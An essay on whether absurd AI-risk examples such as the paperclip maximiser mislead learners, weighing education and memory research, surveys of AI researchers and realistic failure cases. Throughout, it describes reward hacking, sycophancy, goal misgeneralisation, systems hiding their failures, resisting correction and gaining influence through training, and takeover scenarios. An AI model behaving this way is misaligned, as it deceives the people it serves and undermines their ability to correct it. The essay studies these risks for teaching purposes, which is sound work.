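Participants correctly answered an average of 3.29 of the four questions about their own bodies, and were more confident about those answers than about the others. But the group without help didn't use what it knew, and its small improvement could easily be due to chance. The other two groups improved by less than half a question on average. In the third group, 74 per cent agreed with the stated conclusion, but they then answered only 65 per cent of the questions correctly. The final test also repeated the same four questions straight away, so it didn't measure whether anyone could solve a new problem or remember the lesson a month later.

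*Thought Experiments as an Error Detection and Correction Tool* (*Cognitive Science*, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 1,149 participants. The first experiment appears to be Bascandziev's. The experiments varied whether people reasoned about forces on their own bodies or on other objects, and how much they had to relate the cases to one another and argue about the results. Imaginary cases exposed inconsistent beliefs. How far people then corrected their mistakes depended on how much relating and arguing they did, and also on the kind of case.

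If people learn about AI in the same way, someone could accept every step of the paperclip argument without ever connecting it to a customer assistant rewarded for clicks. Writers would probably have to point out the connection, and some readers would still miss it.

### Spinning a very small planet

Extreme cases can be excellent teaching material. In *The Role of Thought Experiments in Science and Science Learning*, Stephens and Clement describe a high-school physics class in which some students believed that the Earth's spin causes gravity. A classmate asked everyone to imagine taping their feet to a small ball in space and spinning it. Because the ball is too small to attract a person noticeably, they would feel only the spin, which works against gravity by tending to throw them off.

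On the real Earth, gravity is strong and the effect of the spin is slight, so it's hard to feel them separately. The student made gravity negligible and the spin very fast. The paperclip example separates intelligence from good aims in a similar way, by removing any reason to sympathise with the machine's goal. However, the physics class had already spent some time studying the ordinary Earth, so everyone could see what the student had changed.

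Newton's imaginary cannon fires a ball horizontally at gradually increasing speeds, and the ball lands farther and farther away until it goes into orbit. Halkia and Velentzas (2025) review classroom studies, including several of their own, in *Thought Experiments: Their Contribution to Physics and the Teaching of Physics*. Most of the upper-secondary students who learned about satellites from the cannon could correct their mistaken ideas about the Earth's gravity and explain why a fast enough object would orbit. In another study, 40 students learned special relativity from Einstein's imaginary train. All could follow the reasoning, and most could use the theory's two basic assumptions to work out its consequences.

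The factory version of the paperclip story also starts with something ordinary, a business that wants to make more of its product. But it usually jumps from the factory to the whole planet without showing when the production target stopped being sensible. Wiener's bottle factory, which goes bankrupt because it makes more bottles than it can sell, is closer to the middle of that range.

Some students who find abstract reasoning difficult change only the objects in an imaginary case, such as a car or a person, while others can also vary quantities such as mass and speed, according to Halkia and Velentzas. A student of AI who changed only the objects might replace the paperclips with stamps and think of the result as a new example, without varying how well the machine's goal matched what people wanted. Great scientists also make mistakes with imaginary cases. Stephens and Clement cite an analysis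 of five cases from the history of physics, in which the errors usually came from setting up the imaginary world or framing the hypothesis, before the thought experiment had started.

Halkia and Velentzas recommend that students work on such cases in groups. The gravity class shows why this might help. In 42 minutes of discussion over two days, the teacher introduced six imaginary cases and the students introduced five, borrowing and improving one another's ideas. But this isn't strong evidence that thought experiments teach physics better than other methods. Stephens and Clement acknowledged that all the evidence of effectiveness at the time came from case studies, and Halkia and Velentzas don't compare the students in their examples with others who learned the same physics another way.

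### Do people remember odd things better?

One advantage of the paperclip machine is that people remember it. Psychologists have found some support for this in the bizarreness effect, a tendency to remember strange material better than ordinary material. In a typical experiment, people read sentences about ordinary events and strange ones, such as a maid licking ammonia off a table, then later try to recall words from the sentences.

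Whether an odd item is easier to remember depends on the items around it. In the first of five experiments in *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, McDaniel and Einstein found that bizarre images improved recall when the same list also contained ordinary ones, but not when each list contained only one kind. McDaniel and Bugg (2008) reviewed a family of similar effects in *Instability in memory phenomena* and found the same pattern, with the advantage disappearing or even reversing in unmixed lists.

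In *The Bizarreness Effect*, McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether surprise explains this, since a strange sentence is more surprising after several ordinary ones. They tried to make bizarre sentences more or less surprising and found that this made little difference.

Part of the explanation seems to be how people search their memories. In an experiment at Texas A&M University, 192 students read ordinary sentences in one room and bizarre sentences in another. Half of the students then tried to recall words from both rooms together, and they remembered 38 per cent of the words from the bizarre sentences and 28 per cent from the ordinary ones. The other half recalled one room at a time, and they remembered 34 per cent from the bizarre sentences and 33 per cent from the ordinary ones. Both groups remembered about the same amount in total, so the bizarre sentences stood out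 in the first group without improving memory overall.

Someone trying to think of ways AI could go wrong is also searching through a mixture of strange and ordinary cases. The paperclip machine may come to mind first for that reason, perhaps making them less likely to think of a health-care algorithm that predicts cost. However, a lecture that used only genies, paperclips and stamps as examples would be like an unmixed list, and its examples might be no more memorable than ordinary ones.

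These experiments can't explain why the paperclips became famous and Bostrom's false utopia didn't, since he described the false utopia so briefly. Remembering a noun for a few minutes is also very different from remembering an argument for twenty years. A person can easily remember that a machine made paperclips but forget what the example was meant to show.

Plausible examples can be memorable too. *Explaining away the impossible*, a paper on how people process unlikely sentences, cites an experiment in which participants learned a pattern and later remembered both items that fitted it and items that broke it better than neutral ones. However, similar studies have had mixed results. Someone who already understands how a proxy can fail might therefore remember the health-care algorithm well because it fits what they know.

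### Interesting but irrelevant

A memorable example can also hinder learning if people remember the wrong part of the lesson. Education researchers use the term *seductive details* for interesting but irrelevant material in a lesson. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* gives the example of a teacher who interrupts an explanation of how lightning forms to mention a strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda. The story is about lightning, but it doesn't help explain how it forms.

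In a 1989 experiment, 93 per cent of people who read a plain text could list all its main ideas, compared with 43 per cent of those who read a version with seductive details. But Tislar and Steelman (2021) point out in *Inconsistent seduction* that the second version was nearly 40 per cent longer, so readers may have missed some of the main ideas because there was more to read.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually report the size of the effect as a number called *g*. To calculate it, researchers take the difference between two groups' average scores and divide it by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

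g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of the group that saw the seductive details, M₂ is the average of the group that didn't, and s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups. J corrects for small samples and is very close to 1 in large ones. A negative g means the details lowered scores. Dividing by s lets researchers combine results from a ten-point quiz with results from a hundred-point exam.

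A 2020 meta-analysis by Kripa Sundar and Olusola Adesope covered 58 studies and more than 7,500 students. Tislar and Steelman report its results separately for studies that tested recall, transfer (using the lesson in a new problem) or both. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, combined 177 results from 50 studies and found a smaller effect.

| Meta-analysis | What the studies tested | Number of results | g |
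|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Recall only | 19 | −0.37 |
| 2020 | Transfer only | 6 | +0.46 (not statistically significant) |
| 2020 | Recall and transfer | 43 | −0.41 |
| 2026 | All learning outcomes | 177 | −0.16 |

On a test where the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.16 means the details lower the average score by 1.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who saw the details would do better than about 44 per cent of the students who didn't, instead of 50 per cent. With a g of −0.41, the figure would be about 34 per cent.

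The 2026 estimate is less than half the size of the two significant ones from 2020, but that doesn't mean seductive details have become less harmful. The newer analysis took several results from many of its studies, used a method designed for such grouped results, and averaged across different outcomes. Comprehension suffered most, followed by recall and then transfer. The analysis attributed the harm mainly to the extra mental effort that irrelevant material demands.

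Both analyses point to some harm on average, but the results of individual experiments often conflict. Tislar and Steelman gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics with interesting details, dull details of matched length and reading difficulty, or no extra details, and later excluded 22 students who had studied the subject before. They expected a list of learning objectives to protect students from the interesting details, but those details reduced recall only among students who had the list. Those students averaged 8.78 out of 10 with interesting details and 9.6 with dull ones. *Testing the seductive details effect* (2021) found that students who read a longer seductive text did better on transfer than those who read a shorter one or none.

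Small samples probably explain some of this disagreement. A simple two-group experiment needs more than 600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16. Tislar and Steelman had fewer than 40 students for each kind of detail, and most students got nearly everything right, which left little room for differences.

Most of these studies also used lessons that lasted only six to twelve minutes, according to Washington State University. Participants in an experiment generally have to read to the end, but someone reading about AI at home can stop at any time. A vivid example that slightly reduces understanding could still teach more people if it keeps them reading, but averages from short laboratory lessons can't show whether this happens.

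### Are the paperclips irrelevant?

Research on seductive details applies to the paperclip machine only if the paperclips are irrelevant to the lesson. They are relevant if a teacher wants to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, because the machine's worthless goal illustrates that point.

The paperclip example is much less useful in a lesson about imperfect measures. A student needs to see that somebody chose a measure, that it stopped matching its purpose, and that higher scores hid the problem. The usual paperclip story explains little of this, and describing how a machine might dismantle a planet would distract from all of it.

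However, most seductive details, like the story about the church in Rwanda, are additions to a lesson that could do without them. The paperclips are usually the story itself, so removing them would leave nothing to read. Tislar and Steelman mention a distinction between details that matter to a lesson's goals and details that matter to how its ideas fit together. In a lesson on imperfect measures, the paperclips would hold the story together while contributing little to the goal. The experiments rarely test material of that kind, so we can infer hardly anything about it from an effect of −0.16.

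Telling people which details are irrelevant may prevent the harm. Tislar and Steelman cite a 2019 study in which seductive details lowered performance only when learners hadn't been told they were irrelevant. They also cite evidence that people who already know a subject may be better at ignoring them. The paperclip story is usually told to beginners, who are the least able to tell whether it is about paperclips, superintelligence or badly chosen goals.

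### Seeing the same problem twice

People often fail to apply a lesson in a new setting even when they remember it. Bascandziev cites work by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, who ran the best-known experiments on this in the early 1980s. Participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. Weak rays from many directions would work, but many participants didn't see the connection to the story until the experimenters told them it would help.

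Comparing two examples makes people more likely to apply what they learned to new situations. In *Learning and Transfer*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) taught negotiation strategies to beginners using short written cases. People who compared two cases of the same strategy were much more likely to use it later than people who studied the two cases separately. In another experiment, more people used the strategy in face-to-face negotiations when they were given more guidance in making the comparison.

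How the examples vary also matters. Quilici and Mayer (1996), in *Role of Examples in How Students Learn to Categorize Statistics Word Problems*, gave students worked examples of several statistical tests. Students who saw each test with different cover stories were more likely to group new problems by the test they required, while students who saw each test with only one kind of story paid more attention to the stories.

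The same reasoning suggests what people might learn from the paperclip machine alone. Suppose a student wants to know which features of the example lead to disaster, and notices four:

- The goal is worthless.
- The machine is far more intelligent than people.
- It cares about nothing else.
- What it pursues differs from what people wanted.

The true explanation might require any one of these four features or any combination of them, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible rules, and the example fits them all. The stamp collector has the same four features, so adding it doesn't eliminate any of the rules.

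Adding the racing boat leaves far fewer rules that a learner could infer from the examples. The boat was not superintelligent and its points were a reasonable measure, but it pursued a single reward that differed from what the researchers wanted. Only those last two features are common to all the examples, so three rules remain: the system pursued a single reward, it pursued something different from what people wanted, or both. The flattery case rules out any rule that requires a single reward, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o against several reward signals at once. The only rule left is that the system pursued something different from what people wanted.

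That rule is too broad, since the reward model whose errors followed a bell curve was also an imperfect measure and still led to better answers for customers. A student would need examples of imperfect measures that worked well to see why only some fail badly.

Real students do more than cross rules off a list, because they use what they already know and a teacher can tell them which feature matters. Still, the exercise suggests that people who have seen only extreme examples will learn mainly to recognise extreme cases. They might see nothing wrong with a plan to choose patients by their expected cost, even though they would quickly reject a plan to maximise stamps. This prediction is an inference from research on other subjects, not a finding of these experiments. A direct test would teach one group with paperclips and stamps and another with paperclips and the racing boat, then ask both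 groups to look for problems in the hospital's plan.

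## Have absurd examples made people underrate ordinary failures?

Nobody seems to have run a test like that, so the evidence on whether absurd-goal examples have done harm is indirect. The criticism combines three independent claims: that the examples make newcomers dismiss AI risk altogether, that they give people a wrong picture of it, and that they draw researchers away from plausible errors.

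### Do newcomers dismiss the risk?

People who doubted that superintelligence should be a priority often asked the blogger Jeff Kaufman for an example of what might go wrong. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he wrote that he had never seen one he could believe, and that "all the examples just seem kind of silly". He quoted five, including Bostrom's paperclips, a machine that wants digits of pi, and the story of Turry. Each one prompts people to ask why anybody would do that, or why they wouldn't do something else. Kaufman thought this made critics "much less willing to engage".

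The other two examples on his list have sensible goals. In one, from a paper that Yudkowsky wrote with three colleagues, a machine looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might plan to build so many robotic laboratories that they damage the biosphere. In the other, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, a drug company's system has the goal of reducing cancer rates. It designs a drug that works well for years and then kills everyone who has taken it, before they are old enough to get cancer. So Kaufman's complaint wasn't only about worthless goals, since a sensible goal doesn't improve an example much if the plot still depends on a secret poison.

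Users of an AI safety forum raised a narrower worry in 2022, after Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the popular version of the paperclip story. One of them argued that nobody will build such a machine, so people who examine the scenario and rightly reject it may reject the wider risk too. Some critics do give the examples as a reason to reject the risk. Pinker called such scenarios self-refuting. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public debates over risk, quotes a *Washington Post* piece that described the danger as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture".

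This evidence is all testimony. Kaufman was describing his own reaction and his impression of other people's, and he stayed interested enough to ask for better examples. People who lost interest in AI risk after hearing the paperclip example probably didn't write about it. The critics who mention thought experiments might have dismissed the risk without them.

Sensible examples draw similar objections. When Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, the example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Researchers who weren't persuaded often raised versions of Kaufman's "why wouldn't you just" questions, saying that people would test such a system first or wouldn't give it an objective that caused the problem.

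Later in 2022, for *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety by how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for people in their own field, and repeatedly complained about philosophy, speculation and a lack of empirical evidence. But as a commenter pointed out, their favourite, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, barely mentions alignment. They may have liked it because it had fewer claims for them to accept.

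Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, assigned readings at random to see whether they changed anyone's mind. The 111 participants, mostly academics who work on machine learning, rated nine statements about AI risk, then read one of four pieces and rated the statements again. One piece was a vivid scenario set in the near future, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed after any of the readings, and no change was clearly more than chance. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 per reading, so the survey could have missed anything but a very large effect.

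Larger surveys suggest that AI researchers take the underlying problem seriously. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues showed some of them a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He warns that a highly capable system will carry out people's requests to the letter even when they wanted something else, as happens in Wiener's magic tales. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Yet of the 671 respondents asked about other people's concerns over future AI, 55 per cent blamed those concerns largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. Some researchers probably accept Russell's version of the problem but reject the version they think the public has heard.

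*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages would mobilise people to demand regulation. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four. Participants chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

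That seems to support Kaufman, but people didn't simply favor messages about ordinary harms over those about extreme ones. Messages about inequality and mental health also did poorly, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could make people more concerned than before. It also can't show whether the messages changed how well people understood the risk.

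### Do people get the wrong picture?

Critics often say that extinction stories make people forget the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how great their impact would be.

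The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
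|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, these effects should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only one of those is significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact. It narrowly missed significance, but it didn't reappear when Hoes and Gilardi measured impact again in a larger experiment. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

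In experiments, a few headlines about extinction didn't seem to make people less worried about present harms. But the experiments used headlines rather than paperclip stories, and they measured worry rather than understanding. Somebody can worry about biased algorithms and still approve a hospital's plan to choose patients by their expected cost. The experiments also can't measure the effect of hearing such stories for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people mistake machines for minds, notes that the results don't show how these stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

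Even specialists seem to know little about the ideas behind the paperclip story. In Field's survey, only 21 per cent said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It may partly reflect that people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. People can also hold the belief without knowing the term, since 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

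Field thinks "cartoonish" public accounts, such as the *Terminator* films, may partly explain the gap between researchers' general concern and their knowledge of the details. One participant, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, also pointed to films in which AI becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans. If killer robots are the main source of the misconception, the paperclip example could help correct it, because the machine has no malice and needn't be conscious.

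The best evidence that the paperclip example itself misleads people is the confusion over which failure it illustrates. The user who started the 2022 forum discussion had seen the example, or ones like it, in Bostrom's book, Miles's videos and Urban's story, and was baffled that Yudkowsky called its usual lesson false. Watching for foolish instructions, the lesson of the factory story, wouldn't have helped with the health-care algorithm or the flattery.

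Another newcomer, writing on a different forum in 2023, readily accepted that a superintelligent machine could have a stupid goal. This person knew about the racing boat, but thought its behaviour was fairly close to what its developers wanted, and couldn't see how training would get from there to killing everyone. The argument about possible goals had convinced this reader, but it hadn't explained how a real system might come to have a bad one.

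### Have researchers neglected plausible errors?

Vivid stories could affect a field because they are easy to discuss. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic says that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make advanced AI "a very easy thing to talk about", but don't show that advanced AI poses the greatest risk.

These stories do not seem to have drawn researchers away from ordinary errors by 2016. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and Urban's story in 2015. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research programme on accidents in practical machine learning. It mentions misspecified objectives in superintelligent agents, but argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly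 speculative and imprecise.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its main example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer rewards it for using bleach, because cleaning more usually takes more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

Amodei and colleagues also discussed a problem with online advertising. Suppose a system has the ordinary goal of showing people useful adverts. It judges usefulness by clicks and shows the popular adverts in larger type. An advert that gets a brief burst of clicks becomes more prominent, so it gets more clicks and may end up permanently on top.

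Other researchers took a similar approach. Krakovna and her colleagues collected real cases of specification gaming. In *Parenting* (2019), a simulated gardener has to water dry plants, which then turn from yellow to green. If its reward is the number of green squares, it can step into a bucket of water that makes the whole garden look green. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) reviews ways to limit accidental damage, including a 2017 method for handling rewards that a designer has unintentionally misspecified. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls "Concrete Problems" a "landmark paper".

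*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search completed in November 2023. Many dealt with practical problems in existing systems, and the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. The search was bound to find many such papers, because its terms included variants of "robust" and it excluded the forums where people discuss paperclips most. The review also doesn't show how many papers studied badly chosen rewards. It has a category called "system misspecification", but the representative papers in that category are about making models forget data and retraining them quickly.

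Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that treating AI safety as a matter of existential risk could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. That may well happen, but their review counts papers, so it can't measure how many researchers never joined the field. The stories probably attracted some researchers too. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include themselves in the AI safety community, say early warnings of mortal danger moved its members to act.

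By 2026, experts were worried about more than one scenario. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 per cent. Badly chosen measures were not among the top five, although the listed risks are so broad that this kind of error could contribute to several of them.

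The absurd examples didn't stop researchers from studying ordinary errors, but they might have delayed or reduced that work. Amodei and colleagues said that wrong objectives had received little attention, but they suggested a technical reason. Side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward in a dangerous way, so earlier systems had given researchers less to study.

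They also warned against treating each bad objective as one designer's incompetence instead of a subject for research. That attitude could easily lead to neglect even without the paperclip example, although the factory story might encourage it because a silly owner is at fault.

Researchers may also have thought that the problem could wait. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 63 per cent of respondents said that working on Russell's problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent said it was more valuable. Most respondents to the 2023 survey called the problem important, but they too generally didn't think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems.

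Commercial pressure and the difficulty of measurement explain the documented failures outside research better than attention to paperclip examples does. In the health-care case, cost was easier to measure than illness. OpenAI released the flattering update because users liked it. Its staff had already discussed sycophancy, so more dramatic dangers hadn't made them forget the risk.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a company can detect an obviously broken advertising system in testing, or replace it after bad results, and lose only some revenue. A company therefore has reason to fix errors that lose money, but much less reason to look for errors that make money, as flattery can when it brings users back.

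Some critics argue that talk of existential risk adds to commercial pressure by increasing hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that faster development then made people worry more about existential risk. Similarly, the paperclip example became famous in the years when developers were making plausible mistakes, but that doesn't mean it caused them.

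### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test the effect on individuals fairly cheaply. They would recruit people who know little about AI and randomly assign them to four groups, each given the same amount to read.

| Group | Reading |
|---|---|
| Absurd | Paperclips and stamps |
| Plausible | The boat race and the GPT-4o update |
| Paired | Paperclips and the boat race |
| Control | An article about AI that describes no failures |

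Everyone would then look at 12 reward designs they hadn't seen before, and decide whether to approve each one. Six would have a serious flaw, such as the bleach reward, the green garden or the hospital's plan to predict cost. The other six would be imperfect but good enough to use. These are necessary because people who have just read about disasters may reject everything. A fair score would be

score = (share of flawed designs rejected) − (share of sound designs rejected)

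Someone who rejects five of the flawed designs and one of the sound ones scores 0.67, and someone who rejects all 12 scores 0. Participants would also explain each rejection, so the researchers could tell whether they had found the flaw or guessed.

The researchers would mainly compare the absurd group with the control group, the absurd group with the plausible group, and the paired group with the plausible group. They would need about 524 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in any one of these comparisons, after correcting for making three. That is roughly 2,100 in total, or a fifth of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

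Before the test, participants could rate how seriously they take AI risk and describe how they imagine AI going wrong. Their answers would also provide evidence on whether the examples lead people to dismiss the risk or picture it wrongly. Many people will already know the paperclip story, so the researchers should ask about it at the end and analyse those people separately. Testing participants on a second set of designs a month later would show whether any difference lasts. The experiment could not show how the examples affected a whole research field over twenty years.

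The comparison with the control group matters most. If people who read about paperclips and stamps spot fewer flaws than people who read about no failures at all, absurd examples make people worse at noticing ordinary errors. If those two groups do equally well and the group given plausible examples does better, absurd examples are harmless but poor practice for this task. If the paired group does at least as well as the plausible group, as research on learning from comparisons suggests it might, a teacher could keep the paperclip example and add the boat example.

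## Which examples should a teacher or writer use?

Teachers could avoid the problems with the paperclip example by using only documented failures, such as the racing boat and the flattering version of GPT-4o. Students would probably get better at spotting plausible errors, but they might underestimate how bad misalignment could become and how hard it could be to correct.

### What realistic examples leave out

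Most of the documented failures ended well. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and the maker of the health-care algorithm helped researchers change its target. A learner could easily conclude from cases like these that misalignment is a bug that the next update will fix. That may be true of most misalignment, but these cases can't show it, because they include only the failures that people found.

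*IABIED Book Review*, a survey of the arguments over Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes critics who defend a careful version of this conclusion. They think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents, such as sycophancy and reward hacking, and they recommend studying and reducing these problems in real systems. This is sensible as long as each new problem shows up while people can still correct it.

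Documented failures have also been fairly small. In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, described how she explains the subject to executives. She said that developers already give models slightly wrong goals all the time, but thought this did little harm because models couldn't yet do anything very consequential and they pursued their goals badly in unfamiliar situations. Both reasons are weaker since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but a teacher has very few cases like that to choose from.

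In nearly all the familiar cases, the reward was at fault, so learners may assume that a correct reward would solve the problem. CeSIA's *Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, uses an experiment with the video game CoinRun to show otherwise. Researchers wanted an agent to collect a coin and rewarded it for doing so, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and ignored coins in plain view. The reward couldn't distinguish "go to the coin" from "go to the end of the level" because both had earned it in training.

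CoinRun is a realistic example of a goal that training produced by accident. But it is a small example with an easy fix, since placing the coin at random during training helps the agent learn the right goal.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that even people who think about AI accidents turn to risks that seem "more realistic and less sci fi" but are much less likely to threaten humanity's future. He thought some of those risks were also less plausible.

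### A catastrophe made of sensible measures

Christiano had already tried to describe a catastrophe without a paperclip machine. *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. Its first half is about measurement. Suppose someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep whichever works best. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning is a powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well we achieve goals that are easy to measure and how well we achieve the rest.

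One of his examples is policing. A city wants less crime, so it uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. In time, the system learns to do this by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. People notice the early problems and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complicated, machines take over choosing the measures too, and people judge those machines by yet another measure. Eventually, any large repair has to overcome millions of systems pursuing simple goals. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because for a while they really will be getting richer.

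The second half is about goals that training produces by accident. A system that wanted influence for its own sake could gain it by doing well in training, so training would reward that system along with those that wanted what their developers intended. Christiano said he didn't know how often this would happen. If it happened often, many automated systems might behave well for years and then fail together during a war or some other crisis, when people could no longer recover.

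This is a much better account of how a sensible measure could lead to disaster than the usual paperclip story. Its weakest point is the claim that people couldn't turn back. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, called the first half "thin" on this and suggested five reasons:

- Companies and governments that gave up the systems would fall behind their rivals.
- Powerful people who profited from them would resist regulation.
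- It would be unclear whether things were getting worse, because the usual measures would be rising.
- Society would come to depend on the systems.
- The systems themselves might oppose a change.

Clarke compared this with the colonisation of New Zealand, in which each Māori chief needed guns because the others had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. In a podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), Christiano gave an answer close to Clarke's last reason. He said that by that stage AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and they wouldn't want anyone to undo the changes.

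A sceptic on a forum for alignment researchers asked why people wouldn't notice the problem, as they usually have. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented a method for solving optimisation problems and used it to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

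The story is a good counterexample to the claim that every bad measure leads to disaster. However, a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar is as plainly absurd as the paperclip goal, so anybody would see the error before following it. If the method had produced a tasty diet that slowly damaged his liver, Dantzig might have followed it for years.

One of Clarke's commenters made the opposite objection, that Christiano's story isn't absurd enough. The commenter argued that if a machine optimises almost any simple measure hard enough, the universe ends up full of "molecular smiley faces" anyway. If so, a single story could begin with the sensible measures and end with the absurd result. But this argument assumes that the optimisation has no limit, and that assumption needs defending.

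For a teacher, the main drawback of Christiano's essay is that it's hard to picture because, like Bostrom's false utopia, it has no central object. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described the most likely scenarios as ones where very few humans understand the most important domains. That is easier to imagine, and a teacher could make it easier still by following one police department or one bank through all the stages.

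### Sucralose and contraception

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to explain how training could give a machine goals that nobody chose, and mostly ignore badly chosen measures. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Humans evolved a taste for sweet things and for sex, which usually led to nourishment and children. They later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and contraception. An alien who knew only what natural selection favours might have expected humans to care only about nourishing food and having children. Similarly, training that rewards helpfulness might produce a machine that wants something else that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

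The book also describes an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to "delight and retain users" so that they can charge higher fees. Once Mink is powerful, it prefers strings of gibberish to conversations with delighted people. This is close to what Yudkowsky says he meant by paperclips, but the example starts from a goal that a real company might have. It is a better teaching example than the factory because readers are unlikely to mistake it for a story about foolish instructions.

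Reviewers disagreed about the book's examples. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the book's treatment of the evolution analogy "excellent" but notes that it passes over several differences. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, says the book is full of examples that "don't quite make sense".

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is useful to teachers because the reviewer had thought little about AI risk before. The reviewer accepted that nobody could have predicted sucralose, but pointed out that it might serve evolution's "goal". Where food is plentiful, a sweet tooth leads to obesity, which harms fertility, so a sweetener without calories could help people have more children. Contraception avoids this problem because it plainly reduces the number of children people have. The reviewer also wrote that analogies "don't tell me where to stop", and found facts about real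 models more persuasive.

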